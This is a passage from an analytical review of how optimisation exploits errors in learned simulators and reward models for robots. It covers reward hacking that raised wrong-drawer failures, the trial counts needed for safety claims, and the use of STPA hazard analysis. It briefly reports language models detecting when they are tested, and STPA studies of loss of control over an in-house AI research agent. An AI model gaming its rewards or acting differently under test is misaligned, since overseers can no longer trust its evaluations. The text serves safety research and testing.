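On the first reference, the fast simulator's top-ranked design was bad, with a regret of 0.771, and the regret of the chosen designs rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the optimisation continued. On the second reference, the top-ranked design was also the best one, and regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199. The search and its choices were identical, so the difference must come from how well the fast simulator's ranking matched each reference. The first reference measured a drawback that the fast simulator left out entirely, so the mismatch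 was closer to a missing goal than to a small prediction error.

More optimisation raised regret only when the language model saw the low-compute simulator's scores and could revise its designs. Over five rounds of revision, average regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742. With best-of-n, it fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.880 to 0.885). One reason may be that regret under best-of-n was already near its maximum. The result is still evidence against treating the number of candidates as a complete measure of optimisation pressure.

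A more capable optimiser can also strengthen the search. At the highest setting, Opus found the design that the approximate simulator scored highest in 86% of runs, and Haiku found it in 60%. Opus's regret was 0.053 higher than Haiku's, though the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 0.1.

Flynn tried using disagreement within an ensemble of low-compute simulators as a warning. Across 28 cases, the median strength of the rank correlation between disagreement and the true shortfall was only 0.094. All the simulators used the same equations with slightly different settings, so they all left out the same cost. An ensemble of simulators with different structures might do better.

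A simpler remedy worked well. Flynn used about a third of the computing budget to re-score the fast simulator's top designs with the reference, then chose the best of those. The average excess regret, measured against the best result any method achieved in each case, was 0.016, compared with 0.305 for the fast simulator alone and 0.034 for using the whole budget on the reference. Re-scoring beat the fast simulator alone in 330 of 360 cases. Flynn chose the fraction using the same data, so it may work less well elsewhere. The remedy also needs an accurate reference that is practical to run, which for a robot often means real trials.

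### When success and failure rise together

A single measure of performance can hide the harm that search does. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot arm using Robometer, a reward model that estimates from camera images whether an attempt followed an instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but in a "wrong-object failure" the robot opened the upper drawer further instead.

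The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the simulator's own measure of success as the reward, the same training raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be chance. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working and missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

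The usual accuracy test also did not reveal the problem. Robometer scored 0.850 at separating successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.539 at separating successes from wrong-object failures. Most failures in the test were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward while penalising movement away from the starting policy. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a kind of outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 over all attempts, so both become more common and low-scoring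 failures become rarer. If every attempt got exactly the average score for its kind, β = 0.5 would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%.

The highest scores matter most under strong optimisation. In a second drawer set-up, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also ran training that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise fed to the policy. In two runs, it concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In the other, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53.

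The problem also occurred on a real robot arm. In 120 trials each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's own measure.

The formula also gives engineers a test to use before training. They run the starting policy, label its attempts, and check whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. The test correctly predicted the result in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. When the task was to stack one of two cubes, the test flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

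The researchers then fixed the reward by re-rendering the final images so that every object not named in the instruction was back in its starting position. After this change, wrong-object failures on the drawer task stayed close to their original rate and success rose by 14.1 points. The optimiser was the same, so correcting one error in the reward was enough to keep training from causing many more of these failures.

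### When more search helps

Bakshi and Bose prove a condition for their standard planner that fits most of these results. Strengthening the search slightly raises the expected true return of a plan drawn according to the planner's current weights exactly when predicted and true returns are positively correlated under those weights. At first, this correlation covers all the proposals, but as the search gets stronger, it comes to depend on the few plans with the highest predicted returns. A scorer can rank the full set well and still misorder the plans it scores highest, so stronger search can raise the true return at first and then lower it.

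*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four patterns as optimisation increases: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Bakshi and Bose observed three of them with the same planner. Performance improved throughout on the window-opening task, improved and then declined on the two walking robots, and declined from the start on the drawer (with 500 labels) and plate-slide tasks. Engineers therefore cannot carry a safe number of plans over from one task to another.

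Search also helps only when the candidates it compares lead to different outcomes. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested a robot system that proposes several actions and picks one by a learned estimate of value. In 82% of the states tested, all the candidates led to the same outcome. The learned estimate did 1.7 percentage points worse than a random choice, but even choosing with perfect hindsight would have raised success by only 1.4 points, so a more accurate estimate could hardly have helped.

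The effect of extra computing time also depends on how the system uses it. According to *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), comparing more actions makes the system more likely to choose one because its prediction is too optimistic, especially among actions that are rare in the training data. Simulating each action more times reduces random variation in its score but not systematic error.

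Some methods make harder search safer. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a language model's results under ordinary best-of-n improved and then declined as n grew, while a penalty on unfamiliar answers kept them improving. But on plate-slide, a penalty for disagreement among the scorers didn't improve the return under hard search.

Stronger search can turn errors that are small on average into failures, and with learned rewards it has done so in language models, planners and policy training. With learned dynamics, there is less evidence that search alone causes harm, and large increases in search have often helped. The two cases overlap because most world-model planners also need some measure of success, and on Push-T that measure caused most of the ranking errors. In both cases, engineers learn more from how the model ranks the plans the optimiser proposes than from its average error.

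## What testing and analysing the whole system can show

When the optimiser picks the actions, a test covers the predictions that the search favours, which makes some errors much easier to find. In the earlier example with rare faulty plans, a tester who checked 200 plans at random had an 82% chance of missing every faulty one. But a planner that compares 1,000 plans picks a faulty one 63% of the time, so five trials of the combined system would have a more than 99% chance of revealing the fault.

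Whole-system tests are therefore good at exposing errors that search has made common. They say much less about failures that stay rare.

### How many trials a claim of safety needs

Suppose the robot damages the drawer with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. The chance of n attempts without damage is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. For small p the chance is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so after n clean attempts the upper limit on the failure rate is about

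3/n

| Attempts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To claim that the robot damages fewer than one drawer in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 attempts without damage, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. If one attempt damages a drawer, the team needs about 4,700 attempts in total, with no further damage. HWM's 35 real attempts at drawers were enough to show that it beat a single-level planner, but far too few to support a claim about damage this rare.

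The limit also holds only for the search strength the team tested. Suppose one plan in a million is faulty, and the planner makes one choice per attempt, comparing 100 plans each time. It picks a faulty plan about once in 10,000 attempts, so it has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without a failure. An engineer then moves the planner to a faster computer, where it compares 10,000 plans per attempt. The world model and the planner's code are unchanged, but the planner now picks a faulty plan about once in 100 attempts, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish.

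The mix of tasks matters in the same way. Suppose one test drawer in ten has stiff runners, and the robot is then used in a building where half the drawers do. If it fails only on stiff drawers, a failure rate of 0.1% in the test becomes 0.5% in use.

Strictly, a team that retrains either part must start the count again, because the new system may have a different p. It can reuse old results only by arguing that the change makes no difference, which is again an argument about the parts. If the team tests 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best record, the optimiser's curse applies to that record, and the team needs fresh trials of that version to estimate its real failure rate. The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, but some recent language models can detect when they are being tested, which weakens inference from any test of the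 whole system.

### Running the test inside a learned simulator

Because real attempts are slow, several groups now run closed-loop tests inside a world model instead of the real environment. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one such model, *ProWorld*. A policy starts from a real observation and picks a short series of movements. ProWorld predicts what several cameras would show afterwards and where the robot arm's joints would be, and the policy uses those predictions to pick its next movements. The tasks took about 25 of these rounds, with the policy frozen throughout.

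Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of three policies on four tasks in the world model ProWorld with those on a real robot. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, two other world models. The real success rates came from 200 runs, or about 17 per combination if the runs were spread evenly, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by more than 20 points. They had also fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings from the same robot and tasks, so the result doesn't show how well it would predict policies' success rates on a new task.

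A high correlation doesn't mean the simulated success rates are right either. If a simulator added 20 points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would stay the same. World models tend to overestimate success because their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. When a policy misses its grasp, for example, the model may still show the object rising with the gripper.

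To counter this, Wang and colleagues added examples of failure. They replayed successful runs in a physics simulator with the arm shifted slightly, so that the gripper missed and the object stayed where it was. These failures made up 10% of the data for the final fine-tuning. The correlation barely moved, from 0.93 to 0.95, but the fitted line between real and simulated success changed noticeably at the low end:

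| Real success rate | Simulated rate, without failure data | Simulated rate, with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |

So the better version still credits a hopeless policy with succeeding about one time in nine.

*DreamTrue* (2026) describes the same fault in its baseline model, which falsely showed weak policies completing grasps. Further training on the effects of different actions cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier for the policies than they really were, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in the simulator. World models can also underrate policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) used an ordinary physics simulator as the reference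 for eight policies. Its own world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. A comparison model had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, which would mislead anyone trying to pick the best one.

Some tests of this kind are easier than they look because they replay recorded actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success for six policies, but the researchers gave the world model the actions that each policy had taken in the real run. *DreamTrue* also used actions from recorded trajectories. In a closed loop, a wrong image can change the policy's next movement, and the simulated run then diverges from the real one. *WALL-SS* (2026) tested policies in a closed loop, with 600 matched pairs of runs in the world model and on a physical robot. Across 30 combinations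 of task and policy version, the two success rates differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

An error of that size is acceptable for choosing which of two rather different policies to try on the robot, but it is too large to support a claim that damage is rare. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires a failure rate accurate to about 0.1 percentage points, and 3,000 simulated runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator.

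### Why agreement can break down after optimisation

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the agreement between a simulator and reality as a correlation over a given set of policies. In most of these studies, the policies had not been optimised against the simulator used to evaluate them, so the simulator's errors had no influence on which policies existed.

A correlation of 0.95 over such a set offers some protection. If the simulator's errors are independent of how good the policies really are, a correlation of r means that error accounts for 1 − r² of the variation in scores, or about 10% here. If an engineer then draws 256 more policies from the same source and picks the one with the highest simulated score, about a tenth of its lead over the average would be error, assuming scores are normally distributed. In the earlier example with 256 plans, error made up half of the lead.

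Training a policy in the simulator is different, because it produces policies unlike those in the set. Suppose all the existing policies pull the drawer by its handle, some well and some badly. A simulator that models handles accurately will rank them correctly. It may also wrongly predict that hooking the top edge opens the drawer every time, and none of the 12 comparisons would reveal this, since none of the policies hooks the edge. Training then produces a policy that does, and the simulator gives it a perfect score. A closed-loop test in the same simulator repeats the error that produced the policy.

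The training curves for WoVR showed a milder version of this, with success in the world model rising while success in the reference simulator lagged behind. A team could test the policy in a second world model that the optimiser has never used. As with an ensemble, this helps only as far as the two models make different mistakes. It also stops helping if the team keeps choosing policies by their scores in the second model, because that is a slow form of optimisation too. The team still needs some trials in the real environment and has to decide where to use them.

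### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis based on Leveson's accident model, is a way to make that decision. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide it into four steps, which apply to the drawer robot as follows.

The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything the people involved are unwilling to accept. For the robot, these could be an injury, a broken drawer or a failure to open the drawer. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Two examples are that the arm puts more force on part of the drawer than that part can bear, and that the arm touches a person. An error in the world model is a possible cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong on this list. Naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint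 that rules it out, such as "the force on every part of the drawer must stay below what that part can bear".

The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. An operator sets the planner's goal and can stop the planner. The planner sends movements to the arm, the arm acts on the drawer, and cameras and joint sensors send information back. The planner's process model includes the world model's predictions. The engineers are above the operator in the diagram. They retrain the world model, choose how many plans the planner compares and approve new versions based on test results.

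Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw. If this robot has only cameras and joint-position sensors, the planner gets no information about how hard the robot is pulling, even though one of the two hazards involves force.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
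|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The planner doesn't release the handle when the drawer jams | Too much force |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The planner pulls while a fingertip is hooked over the top edge | Too much force |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The planner stops the arm only after it has reached someone's hand | Contact with a person |
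| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The planner keeps pulling after the drawer has reached the end of its runners | Too much force |

Each entry needs its situation. Pulling is not unsafe in general, or nobody would have built a robot to do it.

The last step asks how each unsafe command could come about. For pulling on the top edge, there are at least four scenarios:

- The recordings contain no hooked pulls, and the world model wrongly predicts that one would open the drawer. The planner compares thousands of plans and picks the hook because its predicted score is the highest.
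- The gripper blocks the camera's view, so the system puts the handle 3 centimetres too low and the fingertip lands on the edge.
- The engineers approved the planner with 100 plans and later raised the number to 10,000. They didn't repeat the test, because the world model was the same.
- The planner correctly tells the arm to pull the handle, but the gripper slips off and catches the edge on the way.

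The handbook's prompts help an analyst get most of the way to finding the hook. They cover wrong beliefs, including beliefs about how the process behaves and predictions of what it will do next, but they don't mention that a search will favour plans that rely on a wrong belief. An analyst who hadn't heard of model exploitation might write down "inaccurate prediction", assume the error was as rare in use as in the recordings, and move on.

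### From scenarios to tests

The scenarios lead to fairly specific requirements:

1. Test the combined system with the largest number of plans it may ever compare. Start the gripper near the top edge, put force sensors on the drawer, and count every attempt that exceeds the force limit as a failure, even if the drawer opens.
2. Hold the drawer shut and check that the arm lets go before it reaches the limit. The present design would probably fail, since it can't measure force, so the engineers should add a sensor before they bother with the test.
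3. Repeat both tests after any change to the world model, the reward, the planner or the number of plans. The software should also refuse to run a larger search than the last one that passed.

Targeted tests like the first can save a lot of work. Suppose the gripper starts near the top edge in 1% of ordinary attempts. A general test of 3,000 attempts without a failure would include only about 30 of these, so the failure rate from that position could still be as high as 10%. If the team instead runs 300 attempts from that position without a failure, the upper limit falls to 1%. Such failures could then affect at most about one ordinary attempt in 10,000, provided the gripper really does start there in 1% of attempts. The targeted test takes a tenth of the time and gives a limit ten times as strict, but it covers only the scenario the team thought to test.

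### STPA on AI systems, and against older methods

So far, researchers have mostly applied STPA to AI systems built around language models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. He started from a published sketch of a safety argument for the same set-up and looked for ways its safeguards could fail. He found both technical problems, such as a command that doesn't fully take effect when nothing checks the result, and organisational ones, such as staff delaying a shutdown because a project is urgent. The sketch didn't state these factors explicitly, but it wasn't meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them.

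*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts for the fourth step, listing features of AI that could cause people to lose control of a system. One is that an AI may process information much faster than the people supervising it, so a correct command arrives too late. The table covers a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI. It leaves out self-modifying systems and groups of interacting AI agents.

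The most useful of these studies here is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One hazard in the STPA is that the safeguards no longer match what the current model can do. Another method, which looks at how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to an accident, suggested that this could happen overnight if the company installs a new model but keeps the monitoring settings that suited the old one. A planner that gets a faster computer after its safety test has the same problem. Because Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, they couldn't confirm that this failure happens at any company.

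*An STPA Primer* (2013) makes more striking claims about STPA in other industries, in a chapter by Leveson that compares it with older methods. One comparison concerns a blood gas analyser, a medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration had recalled after a serious incident. A team had spent a year on a failure modes and effects analysis, which asks how each part could fail. The team found 75 hazardous scenarios, but not the one behind the recall. One person using STPA found 175 in two weeks, including nine that led to the behaviour that had caused the recall. In another comparison, experts applied several methods to a nuclear plant design without knowing that a plant of that design had already had an accident. Only STPA found a scenario that matched the accident.

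The counts of 75 and 175 are weak evidence, because two methods can divide the same dangers into different numbers of scenarios. Finding the cause of a real accident is better evidence, especially in the nuclear study, where the analysts didn't know about the accident. But there are only a handful of these cases, and the person reporting them invented the method. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Fixing them in time would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also co-wrote the report on the pilot.

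### What STPA can miss

STPA gives no probabilities, so a finished analysis of the drawer robot would list the hooked pull and the slipping gripper side by side without showing which is more likely. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people don't fail at random the way worn-out parts do, so a failure probability for them has little meaning. Carlucci and colleagues add that there is no public data on how often the hazards in their study occur, and that made-up numbers would look more reliable than they are.

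The second reply is convincing for AI companies, where the worst events have no track record. The first reply is weaker for a robot, because a fixed planner with a fixed world model, facing drawers in varying positions, does have a failure rate, which engineers can estimate by running trials. STPA doesn't have to supply that rate as long as somebody runs the tests it suggests.

The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different people would draw different diagrams of the same company and identify different hazards. They reply that the method makes these judgements visible, so others can check them. That only helps if the reviewer knows what to look for. A reviewer who had never come across model exploitation wouldn't notice that the first scenario for the hooked pull was missing.

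STPA doesn't require the analyst to foresee every trick that a search might discover, however. A constraint on the force applied to each part covers the hooked edge, a wedged corner and any other trick that pulls too hard on something. A force sensor that stops the arm at that limit would protect the drawer from all of them, including those that nobody has thought of.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the analysis may be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas say it can be proved that there are only four kinds of unsafe command, but an analyst could still miss unsafe commands of each kind. *An STPA Primer* describes a more formal procedure, developed by Thomas, that checks a command in every combination of listed conditions. For a pull command, the list might cover whether the gripper is on the handle, on the edge or touching nothing; whether the drawer is moving, jammed or fully open; and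 whether a person is within reach. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations to judge. When the method's developers applied this procedure to tables they had written earlier and given to experts for review, they always found missing entries.

The procedure is complete only for the conditions on the list, and *An STPA Primer* acknowledges that engineers can leave out a condition that matters or misjudge a combination. Barrett and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no method of hazard analysis can guarantee to find everything, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer an older method. But it does mean that an analysis that finds no hazards may have missed some. If the drawer is full of wine glasses, a pull that is safe for the drawer may still break them. Adding "contains something fragile" to the list would double the number of situations to 36, and the analyst would probably spot the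 danger at once. If nobody adds it, a closed-loop test can still catch the problem, as long as some of the test drawers contain glasses.
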